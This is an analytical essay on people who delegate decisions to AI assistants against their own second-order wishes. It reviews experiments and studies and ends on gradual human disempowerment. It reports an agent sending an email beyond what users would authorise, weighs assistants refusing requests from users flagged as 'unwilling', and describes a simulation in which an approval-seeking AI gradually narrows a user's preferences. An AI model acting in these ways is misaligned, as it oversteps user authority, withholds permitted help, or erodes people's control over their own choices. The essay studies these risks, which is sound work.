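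Someone's choice between menus can also reveal a conflict that their clicks don't show. Suppose Mira valued deciding at 1 and felt a pull of only 0.6 toward the button. By the formula, she would always decide for herself, so her record would look like that of someone who loves deciding. But she would rather have the button removed, because resisting it subtracts 0.6 and leaves the longer menu worth only 0.4 to her.

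Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed a laboratory experiment to find such people. Participants had to do a tedious task while tempted to read a story. Toussaert asked which menus they preferred, with or without access to the story, then used a random mechanism to carry out their preferences. Some of those who wanted the story removed therefore had to face it anyway, and Toussaert could see whether they resisted. A developer could adapt the design by asking users whether they want a delegation button and then, with their agreement, leaving it in place for some of those who don't.

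The compulsive but willing delegator is harder to identify this way. Suppose someone values delegating at 1 and also feels a pull of 1.2 toward it, for a total of 2.2 again. She values the longer menu at 1 and the menu with only "decide" at 0, so she would keep the button, just as a wholehearted delegator would.

#### Why an unwilling delegator might keep the button

Someone who would be better off without the button may still not remove it. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari on people who chose a larger, later payment when both payments were far off but switched to a smaller, earlier one when it was close. When Casari offered these people a way to commit to the later payment, 61.5% took it if it was free, but only 17.9% if it cost $2. A developer who charged for removing the button, or hid the setting three screens down, would miss most of the people who wanted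 it removed.

Others overestimate their future resolve. At three American health clubs, customers on monthly contracts paid an average of about $17 per visit, though they could have paid $10 per visit instead. If Mira is sure she will start making her own decisions tomorrow, she won't see the need to remove anything.

The button's pull may also affect her choice about the menu. If the assistant asks about the button at eleven at night, after three hours of job adverts, the boredom that makes her press it could also make her keep it. An observer would then conclude that the button doesn't tempt her, when she is actually too tempted to give it up.

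### Does removing the button show a second-order desire?

Nehring (2006), in *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, interprets such choices as second-order preferences. This interpretation is appealing because if Mira removes the button, she is acting to influence which of her desires prevails, rather than just telling the assistant about a wish.

*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) describes someone who cares about which preferences her choices express. In the basic model, the value of choosing an option is how ideal she thinks it is, minus how ideal she thinks some reference option on the same menu is. If the menu never changes, neither does the amount she subtracts, so her second-order preference looks exactly like an ordinary preference among options. Ji therefore concludes that we need different menus to tell the two kinds of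 preference apart.

But Ji's formula doesn't imply that every unwilling delegator would remove the button. Suppose that, by Mira's ideals, deciding is worth 1 and delegating is worth 0. If deciding is her only option, it scores 1 − 1 = 0, because she had no alternative to give up. If she can also delegate and compares herself with the worst option, deciding scores 1 − 0 = 1, which she may feel as pride. Delegating scores 0, so she loses nothing by keeping the button. If she compares herself with the best option, deciding scores 0 and delegating scores −1, which she may feel as guilt. She should then remove the button if there is any chance she will press it.

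The proud version of Mira is closer to having a second-order volition. Without a button, she might decide only because she has to, so removing the button is evidence that Mira would rather end up deciding, but not that she has a second-order volition. Keeping the button is not strong evidence that she lacks one.

Ji also distinguishes preferring a preference, which means preferring to behave as if one had it, from wanting to be in a certain state of mind. Frankfurt's therapist wants to crave a drug but never intends to take it. We couldn't discover this wish by offering him menus with and without the drug, since he would happily choose one without it.

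#### Guilt and the wish to impress

Guilt could make Mira remove the button even if she saw nothing good in deciding. Suppose delegating is worth 2.2 to her, but she later feels guilty about her father, which is worth −3 to her. When she is bored, she forgets about the guilt, so she presses the button 90% of the time, as before. But when she thinks calmly, committing to delegating is worth −0.8 and committing to deciding is worth 0, so she removes the button, just as she would in Model B.

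Gul and Pesendorfer's formula correctly describes this version of her. They call u a *commitment ranking*, and she would rather commit herself to deciding. But that doesn't show that the ranking reflects her values, because she would want the button back if her father changed his mind.

Guilt can also have the opposite effect. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a model by Igor Kopylov in which people may prefer a shorter menu so that they don't feel guilty about not choosing the best option. If Mira felt this kind of guilt, she might tell the assistant to stop asking whether she wants to take over. She would look like a wholehearted delegator, even though she wants the question to stop because it bothers her.

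Mira might also remove the button to impress someone. Suppose Model A is correct and her career coach can see her settings. Removing the button leaves her 2.2 worse off, but if the coach's admiration is worth 3 to her, she will remove it anyway, and perhaps ask another assistant to choose her jobs.

People sometimes give things up because of what others might see. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment in which participants could either divide $10 with another person or take $9 and leave, in which case the other person would never hear about the $10. Eleven of the 40 took the $9. They could have kept the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar to keep the other person from knowing that they had chosen how much to share.

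A developer could reduce the effect of an audience by letting Mira change the setting in private. This wouldn't remove her guilt, and she might still care what the assistant "thinks" of her. The developer could also ask why she removed the button, but would then be relying on her words as well as her choices.

### What other methods take for granted

Several methods are meant to separate what people value from what they do, without requiring anyone to choose between menus. Each gets around the theorem by assuming something about the mistakes people make.

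The simplest assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. Lyngs and colleagues point out that a method based on this assumption may conclude that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit wants to smoke. Applied to Mira, the method yields Model A.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman allowed for more systematic mistakes in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their method estimates a person's preferences together with any false beliefs and any tendency to give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, the method can infer that she preferred the café but gave in when the doughnuts were near. If she takes a longer route that avoids the shop, it can infer that she expected to be tempted.

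This method works for conflicts that show up as changes over time. Mira's conflict may not, since she has both desires at once and might hand over next month's decisions as readily as today's. If her pull toward delegating doesn't depend on how soon the decision comes, the method has no reversal to detect and may treat the pull as a preference.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a user of an online platform as having an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each video or post, the reflective part can consider whether to continue only if the impulsive part doesn't simply carry on. A long session may therefore mean that the content is worthwhile or that it is hard to stop, and a platform that maximises the time people spend on it can make them worse off.

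By this reasoning, ninety clicks on a delegation button are a poor measure of how much Mira values delegating. But the model also assumes that what the reflective part wants is what is good for the user. Arpaly and Schroeder would question that assumption for the Mira who runs a choir, because her readiness to let others choose may be more a part of her than her reflective ideal is.

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed using return visits instead. They assume that an impulse to come back fades quickly, while the benefit a person got from earlier visits affects her returns for much longer. They try to separate the two by examining when people return. Someone who reopens an app after five minutes may be acting on impulse, but someone who returns after two weeks away more likely found it useful.

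That may be reasonable for videos, but it is less reliable for job decisions. Mira's dislike of adverts might last for years, in which case she would return after a fortnight under either model. She might also return because a rejection letter arrived that morning. If the assistant found her a job she loved, she might not return at all.

A person's choices may also change because she is learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who starts out acting badly by her own standards and gets better at it. The paper proves that some methods can infer her goals under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. If Mira made 5% of her decisions in January and 40% in June, an observer who assumed that she was learning to pursue a fixed goal might conclude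 that she had wanted to make her own decisions all along. But if she is an aspirant in Callard's sense, she is acquiring the goal as well as the skill, and the goal was only partly hers in January.

#### Asking, and reading what people write

A system could instead tell people what it has inferred and ask whether they endorse it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest this for systems that recommend films and other content. They call something a "guilty pleasure" when a person likes it but dislikes liking it. If a system learned from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, it could ask whether this fits their broader preferences and treat it as an anomaly if it doesn't.

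Mira's assistant could similarly ask, "You've left most of these decisions to me. Is that how you'd like it?" Her answer could be more informative than the clicks, though the question may affect a wish she hasn't fully formed.

The timing of the assistant's question also matters. The article by Lyngs and colleagues describes a fictional meeting at a technology company, where one executive proposes asking users from time to time whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another would rather have users review their past activities and rate how well each fits their ideal self. A third objects that regret is an imperfect guide, since people might have regretted the alternative even more. Mira might say as she clicks that delegating is exactly what she wants, but on Sunday she might rate that click two out of ten for how well it fits her ideal self.

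A language model can also use evidence that a record of clicks leaves out. Over several months, Mira may have written "sorry, you again" or "I'll do the next one, I promise". Most human readers would take these remarks as signs of reluctance, and a model trained on human writing could learn to do the same. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it would absorb people's normative assumptions. It would also absorb their disagreements and their bias toward desires they approve of. An apology may also not show reluctance, since some people apologise to everyone, including software.

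### How often a detector would be wrong

Suppose a developer nevertheless built a fairly good detector for unwilling delegators. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 people who delegate are unwilling. The detector flags 80% of them, but also 20% of everyone else.

If 100 of 1,000 people were unwilling, a detector that is right about 80% of the people in each group would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. Only about 31% of the 260 people flagged would be unwilling, because the other group is so much larger.

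The result depends heavily on how common unwilling delegators are. If 2% of delegators were unwilling, only about 8% of those flagged would be unwilling. If 30% were unwilling, about 63% of those flagged would be.

Whether 31% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the flag. If it refused to choose for anyone flagged, it would turn away 80 people who had a second-order volition against delegating and 180 who did not. To be worthwhile, the refusals would have to benefit each of the 80, on average, more than 2.25 times as much as they harmed each of the 180, and they may not benefit the 80 at all. If the assistant only added a line offering to let the person take over, the 180 would lose a few seconds each. The detector is more useful for ruling out unwillingness, since only 20 of the 740 people it doesn't flag, under 3%, are unwilling.

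Testing people twice probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the two tests' errors wouldn't be independent. If the detector flags someone because she apologises a lot, it will probably flag her again next week. If the errors were independent, 64 unwilling delegators and 36 others would be flagged both times, so 64% of those flagged twice would be unwilling.

A real developer would also have to measure the detector's error rates. To learn that it catches 80% of unwilling delegators, the developer needs a group of people already known to be unwilling. Their clicks can't identify them, for the same reasons that apply to Mira's clicks. The developer could pick people who removed the delegation button, but some of them would have done it out of guilt or to impress a coach. Another option is to pick people who said they wished they wanted to decide, but some of them would only admire people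 who decide for themselves. Either way, the measured 80% would be the rate at which the detector agrees with the developer's chosen sign of unwillingness, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

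## What studies of assistants and recommender systems show

To check a detector for unwilling delegators, a developer needs to know what some real people want to want. Research on how people use AI can measure at least four different things about someone like Mira: what she did, what she approved of at the time, what she later regretted, and what she wanted to want. She could press the button, give the result a thumbs up, never regret it, and still wish she had wanted to choose for herself, so data on her clicks, ratings and regrets could miss that wish.

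### A week of conversations with Claude

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. A conversation in which a man has Claude script his messages to an ex counts, even if the messages suit him perfectly.

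Language models did the classifying. A small one discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. Anthropic, which published a summary of the research, gives these approximate rates:

| Type of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
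|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure nearer 9.5% for relationships.) The rate for education and career was also below 1%, but that category made up over a third of conversations and presumably included a lot of homework. When people did hand over significant actions, the most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers.

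Mira's request would probably count as moderate potential for distorted action, because she is handing over one important decision. "Severe" is for people who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. A wholehearted delegator who made the same request would get the same grade, since the scale doesn't account for Mira's extra sentence. Sharma and colleagues don't assume that either of them is worse off. They say deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority.

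#### "It wasn't me"

Some conversations showed signs that the potential had become real. For actions, the rate was 0.018%, or about one conversation in 5,600. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their intuition.

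Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, these people were disowning something, but it was a message and not necessarily the desire to have Claude write it. A man could wholeheartedly want Claude to write to his sister and then find that the letter didn't sound like him. Many of the messages also led to arguments, rejection or being blocked, so some of the regret may have been about the result. Mira, by contrast, already had her wish when she asked.

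Another group in the same data is closer to Mira. The researchers describe some people with severe reliance on Claude who consulted it before almost everything they did and kept returning compulsively, despite saying they intended to act independently. Their stated intention at least conflicted with their behavior. However, they were often in acute distress, while Mira is a competent woman who is bored by job adverts.

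#### Why people liked it

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They found that interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, for each of the three types. The share was well below the baseline when there were signs that the user had actually taken a distorted action, but it stayed above the baseline when the user had apparently come to believe something false, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

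The fall in ratings is partly to be expected, because the signs of a distorted action often include the user expressing regret, and people who have just done so are unlikely to click thumbs up. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give one, and each applies to a whole conversation. Users were not shown an alternative in which Claude asked what they thought before telling them what to do.

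The researchers offer two explanations for the high ratings. People may like handing over a decision in the moment even though it doesn't serve them in the long run, in which case training an assistant on momentary approval is a mistake. Or people may have a robust desire to defer. Mira would be pleased on Saturday under either explanation, but under the first she would wish by Wednesday that she had worked it out herself, while under the second she would be just as pleased as before. The researchers examined each conversation separately and didn't follow people over time, so they could observe only how people felt at first.

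Following people until Wednesday could show whether their desire to delegate lasts, but not whether they want to act on it. A smoker can crave cigarettes for forty years and hate the craving throughout. Mira's desire to delegate might be just as lasting and unwelcome, while someone else might hand over a decision on a whim and be entirely happy with that. Even if Sharma and colleagues could show that people have a robust desire to defer, they wouldn't have shown that those people delegate wholeheartedly.

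This matters to developers because they use human judgments to train *preference models*, which predict which responses people will prefer and help shape an assistant's behavior. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Its choices didn't change the rate of disempowering responses much. On these prompts, at least, training on people's preferences wouldn't have corrected the problem or made it much worse.

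### Students who made their own rules

A study of programming students came closer to recording how people wanted themselves to behave. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026) asked 217 students in a Python course to write contracts with themselves about using AI. The course allowed AI if students disclosed it. In week 2, students wrote down what they wanted from the course and when they would and wouldn't use AI. They revisited these rules in weeks 5 and 11, and 185 completed the last step. Nobody enforced the contracts, and students got a little credit for completing each step, whatever they wrote.

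Many of the rules were specific. One student would ask an AI only after being stuck for 30 to 40 minutes, and another would word requests so that the AI gave help without giving the answer. But some students planned to use AI freely, and two of them don't sound like unwilling delegators. One expected to spend their working life correcting code written by a computer and saw no reason to learn differently. The other cared more about getting the points than about understanding.

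Of the 185 students who finished, 58% said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI, 13% said they had forgotten about it between steps, and 11% (21 students) said they had valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure. These categories overlap and are self-reported. Padiyath and colleagues also asked students whether they had stuck to their rules, modified them or abandoned them, but don't report how many gave each answer, so it is unknown how many of the other 89% kept to theirs.

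The 21 students are the best candidates for unwilling delegators. One described starting assignments far too late and then using AI under pressure to submit on time. If this student wanted to be moved by the desire to learn, but at midnight was moved by the desire to be finished, the conflict is the same as Mira's. But the student may instead have decided at midnight that passing mattered more than learning that week, and been content to act on that. The student would have broken the rule in both cases. A rule about when to use AI governs conduct, and someone can adopt one without any view about which desire should make them follow it.

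The students who forgot their contracts fit less well, because someone who doesn't think of a rule isn't struggling against it. They may still have wanted to be people who remembered.

Interviews can reveal a struggle that isn't visible from a broken rule alone. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students commonly described not wanting to use AI but feeling powerless to avoid it. Some compared their use to addiction, to convey a loss of control rather than enjoyment. A few described AI as having a will of its own and working against them, much as Frankfurt's addict describes his craving. But these students also felt ashamed, and some hid their use from others. As with Mira and her father, it is hard to tell how much of their reluctance would remain if nobody disapproved.

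In one respect the contracts resembled the instruction Mira might have given the assistant on Monday, but the students made them with themselves. They left the contracts in a document they opened three times, and the AI tools had no information about them. Padiyath and colleagues want to test next whether showing students' goals to the tools helps.

### Regret over an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, use the term *delegation regret* in a sense that doesn't describe Mira, although the name suggests it would. They had 20 computer science students use the AI agent OpenClaw for five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor and comparing three internship offers. After each task, the students rated it on several five-point scales and wrote about what had seemed most confusing or risky.

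The email caused the most trouble. OpenClaw wrote and sent it without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students complained about this. They rated their desire for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but regretted that the agent had acted beyond what they would have authorised. One student admitted having told it to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

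That regret is about a step the agent took, whereas Mira's conflict is about the desire behind her request. Someone who delegates wholeheartedly could feel the regret without the conflict. If his assistant accepts the museum's offer and also, without asking, emails his current manager to resign, he may be furious even though he has never wished to choose his own jobs. Previewing the email would have solved his problem, but a preview wouldn't solve Mira's, because she could read the acceptance letter, approve it, and still wish she had wanted to choose.

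The study couldn't have detected a wish like hers. The researchers gave the students the tasks, so no student had to want to hand anything over. They also inferred regret from written comments and the wish for approval, without asking the students to rate how much they regretted delegating.

The internship task looks most like Mira's job search, and students wanted little control over it: their average score for wanting the agent to ask first was 2.50. But OpenClaw only recommended an internship. Accepting one would have been visible to other people and hard to undo, as the email was. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing an adviser to consult from authorising it to act.

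### A survey with no question for Mira

Wheeler and colleagues published the full questionnaire from their survey of 289 American adults, so we can check how Mira would have appeared in the results. She would answer "the entire amount" when asked how much of the task she wanted an AI to do. People who wanted an AI to do a lot or all of a task then saw a list of reasons in favour, such as tedium and stress. Only people who wanted it to do little or nothing saw reasons against, such as enjoying the task or finding it too personal.

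No question asked people what they wished they wanted. Mira would tick "repetitive or tedious" and find no option that described her reluctance, though she could type it into a box marked "Other". The question about life becoming less fulfilling is closest to her wish, but a person can worry about losing something she already enjoys, and Mira doesn't enjoy choosing jobs.

People who wanted at least some automation could also describe how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of the usable answers, they asked it to act or to produce the finished result, and in 8.8% they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. The 8.8% probably underestimates how many want the final say, because nobody prompted them to mention it. Wanting the final say is a desire about who decides, so Mira could have it or lack it without changing what she wants to want.

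### Articles people would ideally want to read

The most direct attempt to measure what people want to want comes from research on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and articles people see online. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 social media posts of news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers then trained one set of models on these ratings to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

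They then recruited 6,488 new people. Each rated 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The recommendation was based on the person's predicted actual preferences, their predicted ideal preferences, or chance. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
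|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, so the later ratings don't come only from people who liked the look of it. The results suggest that a system can give people less of what they are drawn to and still leave them more satisfied with how they spent their time, though a company that counted only clicks would have concluded the opposite.

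It is less clear that "ideally" picked out a second-order desire. Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one a person desires to hold, which is close to Frankfurt's idea. But someone who says she would ideally want to read about pensions may mean that she would read about them if she had more time, or that the subject is worth knowing about. She may not wish she were keener on it. Even if she does, she wasn't asked whether she wants that keenness to move her to read. In the main experiment, nobody stated an ideal preference for the recommended article, because the models predicted it from other ratings.

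The ideal recommendations also required people to give up little of what they actually wanted. In a check on the original group, the article chosen for people's ideals scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference than the article chosen for their actual preferences, and only about four points lower on actual preference. Mira would give up more, since she would lose a free Saturday and get a task she dislikes.

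#### What has followed

Later work has concentrated on letting people say what they want from a feed. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds feeds from intentions users state in their own words. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds based on stated values, and the researchers concluded that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement. The feeds were for imaginary people, however, so the participants' choices don't show which desires they themselves wanted to have.

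Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts. Someone who dislikes a gaming clip after watching several might see a suggestion to avoid gaming videos. The extension then adjusts the feed. Over ten days, 15 people used either this version or one that waited for them to set their preferences and start the adjustment. People wanted to see 49.3% of the content in their feeds with the prompts, compared with 20.3% without them.

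The difference in effort was even larger. People who got prompts refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, and the others 0.14 times, or about one change among seven people. If this holds for assistants, a developer who gives Mira a setting for her wish and waits for her to find it will learn almost nothing. But the prompts also suggested preferences, some of which people may not have had before. With 15 participants, the study can't separate the preferences that prompts revealed from those they created.

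#### A job is not an article

The fact that Mira would later thank an assistant for following her ideal preference doesn't establish that it should. A recommender system that suggests an even-handed political report leaves the person free to ignore it and read the gossip, but an assistant that acts on Mira's wish by declining to choose withholds what she asked for.

The ideals also differ in that an algorithm can serve a reader's ideal by choosing the right article for her, whereas Mira's ideal is to choose for herself, so an assistant can't satisfy it by picking an employer, however good its taste. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm or chance picked the article in every condition, and nobody could browse all ten and choose for themselves. The results therefore don't show whether people are better off when a system encourages them to decide.

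Choosing an article is also a small decision that people make often. Someone who regrets a two-minute article can read a different one straight away, and after a month the system has hundreds of reactions to learn from. Mira accepts only one job, and by the time she can tell whether the decision was well made, the other employers have hired someone else.

### The measurement still missing

The table sorts the main studies by what they measured.

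| Study | What people did | What they approved of at the time | What they regretted | What they wanted to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | Requests, and actions they mentioned | Thumbs up or down | Only what they told Claude in the same conversation | Not measured |
| Padiyath and colleagues | Self-reported AI use | Not measured | Asked, but numbers not reported | Partly, through personal rules |
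| Pochampally and colleagues | Five assigned tasks | Ratings after each task | Inferred from comments | Not measured |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Whether they had used AI for the task | Hypothetical preferences | Not measured | Not measured |
| Khambatta and colleagues | Whether they chose the article | Enjoyment | Whether their time was well spent | Predicted from other people's stated ideals |
| Barua and colleagues | What they watched | Whether they wanted to see it | Not measured | Partly, through reflective preferences |

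None of them asked people, as they handed over a real decision, which desire they wanted to act on. A study could do this without much new technology. Suppose researchers recruited 1,500 people who were looking for work and gave them an assistant for three months. For a random 1,000 of them, the assistant would occasionally respond to a delegation request with four short questions:

- How much do you want me to decide this?
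- How much do you want to decide it yourself?
- Which of those two desires would you rather act on, or don't you mind?
- Do you wish you wanted to decide more than you do?

Mira might answer nine out of ten, three out of ten, "the desire to decide", and yes. A wholehearted delegator would rather act on the desire to delegate. Someone like Frankfurt's therapist would say the same but answer yes to the last question, because he wants to have a desire without acting on it. A wanton delegator wouldn't mind, but a person who had never thought about it might not mind either.

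The assistant should tell people beforehand that it will do as they ask whatever their answers, and then do so. Otherwise people would learn to give whichever answers got it to comply. The other 500 people would get no questions until the end, so that the researchers could see whether being asked had changed how often people delegated. The researchers would also need to ask similar questions about a sample of the decisions people kept for themselves, or the study would miss those who decided reluctantly.

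The researchers would ask the third question again a week later and once more after three months, to help separate a passing preference from a lasting one. They would ask whether the person regretted the result, regretted a step they hadn't authorised, or regretted handing over the decision at all. They should ask the last of these questions before the result is known, since a bad job could make anyone wish they had chosen it themselves. They could also ask about failed attempts to cut down, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) lists among the clinical signs of addiction. The answers would help distinguish people who can't stop delegating from people who find it convenient.

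All of this relies on what people say. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that replacing behavior with stated preferences is no solution, because people often can't explain their preferences. The third question partly avoids that problem because people only have to say which desire they side with, not where it came from. The researchers could also check the answers against a choice by offering people a free, private way to remove the delegation button for two weeks. As in Toussaert's experiment, they would carry out only some of the requests.

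If 10% of the 1,000 turned out to be unwilling delegators, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, and developers could use a measured figure instead of an invented one. But they would also need to know whether an assistant could use the answers. To test this, the assistant could add one line to a random half of the decisions, offering to let the person take over. If unwilling delegators accepted much more often than wholehearted ones, the offer would be worth making to people like Mira. If they ignored it just as often as wholehearted ones did, it would not be helping them act on the desire they said they wanted to act on, and developers would have to try something else.

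## Whether following people's intent would keep them in control

Even a perfect study of what people want to want would not show what happens when millions of people, as well as firms and governments, delegate decisions at once. Mira gives up little control by letting an assistant pick one job, but people as a whole could lose much more, even if every assistant did exactly what its principal intended.

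### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly, without the deception and seizure of power that such stories usually involve. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures stay roughly in line with human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages, for instance, would lose revenue if it ruined them.

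If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, a firm can grow without keeping any workers content, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. These losses of influence also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. They think it could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. They also say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

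*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Delegation becomes dangerous when they permanently lose that ability. By this standard, Mira's request is harmless as long as there is a next decision to make and she can make it herself.

### The reassuring argument

Someone who hears this might reply that intent alignment already rules it out.

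1. Intent-aligned AI does what people intend.
2. People do not intend to lose control of their lives.
3. So intent-aligned AI would not take that control from them.

(Strictly, an intent-aligned system only tries to do what people intend. The argument has a problem even if it never makes a mistake.)

If "intend" refers to what people ask for, the second premise is false of someone who hands over enough of her decisions. Mira asks an assistant to take one decision from her. Suppose she goes on to hand over decisions about her pension, where she lives, what she reads and which friends she sees. She intends each handover and never asks to be made powerless, but by the end she controls very little of her life.

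The second premise may still be true of her second-order volitions. She wants to be moved by her desire to choose, so in that sense she doesn't intend to give up control. But then the first premise has to use "intend" in the same sense, and it is false of any assistant that simply does as she asks. The argument seems sound only if we take the first premise to be about requests and the second to be about second-order volitions.

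Second-order desires aren't the whole explanation. A man might want to run his own life and also want an assistant to make each of fifty decisions for him, much as someone can want to save money and still buy lunch out every day. Both desires are first-order, and he doesn't wish he wanted anything different. They conflict only because the fifty decisions add up. An assistant might help him just by telling him how many decisions he has handed over.

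A defender of the argument could say that sensible people will keep many decisions for themselves. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives some support for this by showing that it makes sense to be willing to delegate every decision to an AI only under very demanding conditions. If the AI shares the person's values, she must totally trust its beliefs, and if its values differ from hers, they must be almost perfectly aligned. But this is a reason to keep decisions that the AI might get wrong, and that reason weakens as assistants improve. Mira's case assumes that the assistant chooses at least as well as she would. She could also hand over most of her decisions one at a time without ever being willing to hand over all of them.

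Limiting assistants to advice might not preserve people's control either. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains control as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. The harm an answer can do depends on how readily the user follows it, which changes with use, so a developer's finding before release that no single answer would do much harm may no longer hold later.

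### If assistants followed second-order volitions

Developers could try to repair the argument by building assistants that follow second-order volitions. In the first premise, "intend" would then have the sense that makes the second premise true of Mira. But she is only one of the five job-seekers, and the repair has a different effect on each.

Unwilling delegators like Mira would keep making their own decisions if the assistant detected the conflict, but it usually can't do so from behavior alone. Even if it did, Mira could send the same message to a rival company's assistant.

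The wholehearted delegator and the compulsive but willing one would hand over as much as before. So would the wanton delegator, if the assistant defaulted to following the request. Even if the second premise is about volitions, it is not true of these three, because none of them wants to be moved by a desire to stay in control.

The reluctant decider might lose decisions she now keeps, if the assistant mistook her wish to let go for permission to take over.

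The number of people who delegate might change little. Suppose 1,000 people delegate a decision, 100 of them unwillingly, while another 500 make the decision themselves, 100 of them reluctantly. If the assistant detected every conflict and acted on it, it would return the decision to 100 people and take it from another 100, so 1,000 would still delegate. If it never took decisions away from anyone, 900 would still delegate.

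Those 900 may matter most for society as a whole, even though nothing is wrong with any of their requests. The legal scholar Thomas A. Smith discusses people like them in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. Following that advice is often rational each time. But following it over a whole career, and in institutions that ask people to justify themselves only when they depart from it, may weaken the abilities that human control depends on. Kant attributed people's dependence on others' judgment to a lack of courage. Smith replies that this dependence comes from a series of sound decisions, so telling people to be braver won't end it.

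### Assistants that change what people intend

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems will also change people's desires, which the argument so far has taken as given. A person's *agency*, in their sense, is roughly how many worthwhile goals she will be free to choose and able to achieve in the future. They think AI systems that aim only at what people intend will tend to reduce agency, even if the systems are truthful and don't seek power.

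Their argument has two main steps. First, an intent-aligned system looks for actions that people would approve of, but people are poor judges of their own agency and can still feel in control after they have lost it. Second, people are easier to satisfy when their goals are simple and predictable. A system that is good at winning approval may therefore come to favour actions that simplify what people want, even if nobody designed it to.

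Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding on average. When only random outside influences changed how much she valued each option, she kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated to be best and slightly raised that option's value to her. Each increase was only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but she increasingly chose a single option. Fixing the AI's estimate of her values at the start reduced this effect but didn't prevent it.

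Such small nudges could matter because nudges in the same direction add up, while random influences largely cancel out. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically leave a net change of about 100. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50, which is not negligible. The nudges tend to go in one direction because raising an option's value makes the AI more likely to recommend it again.

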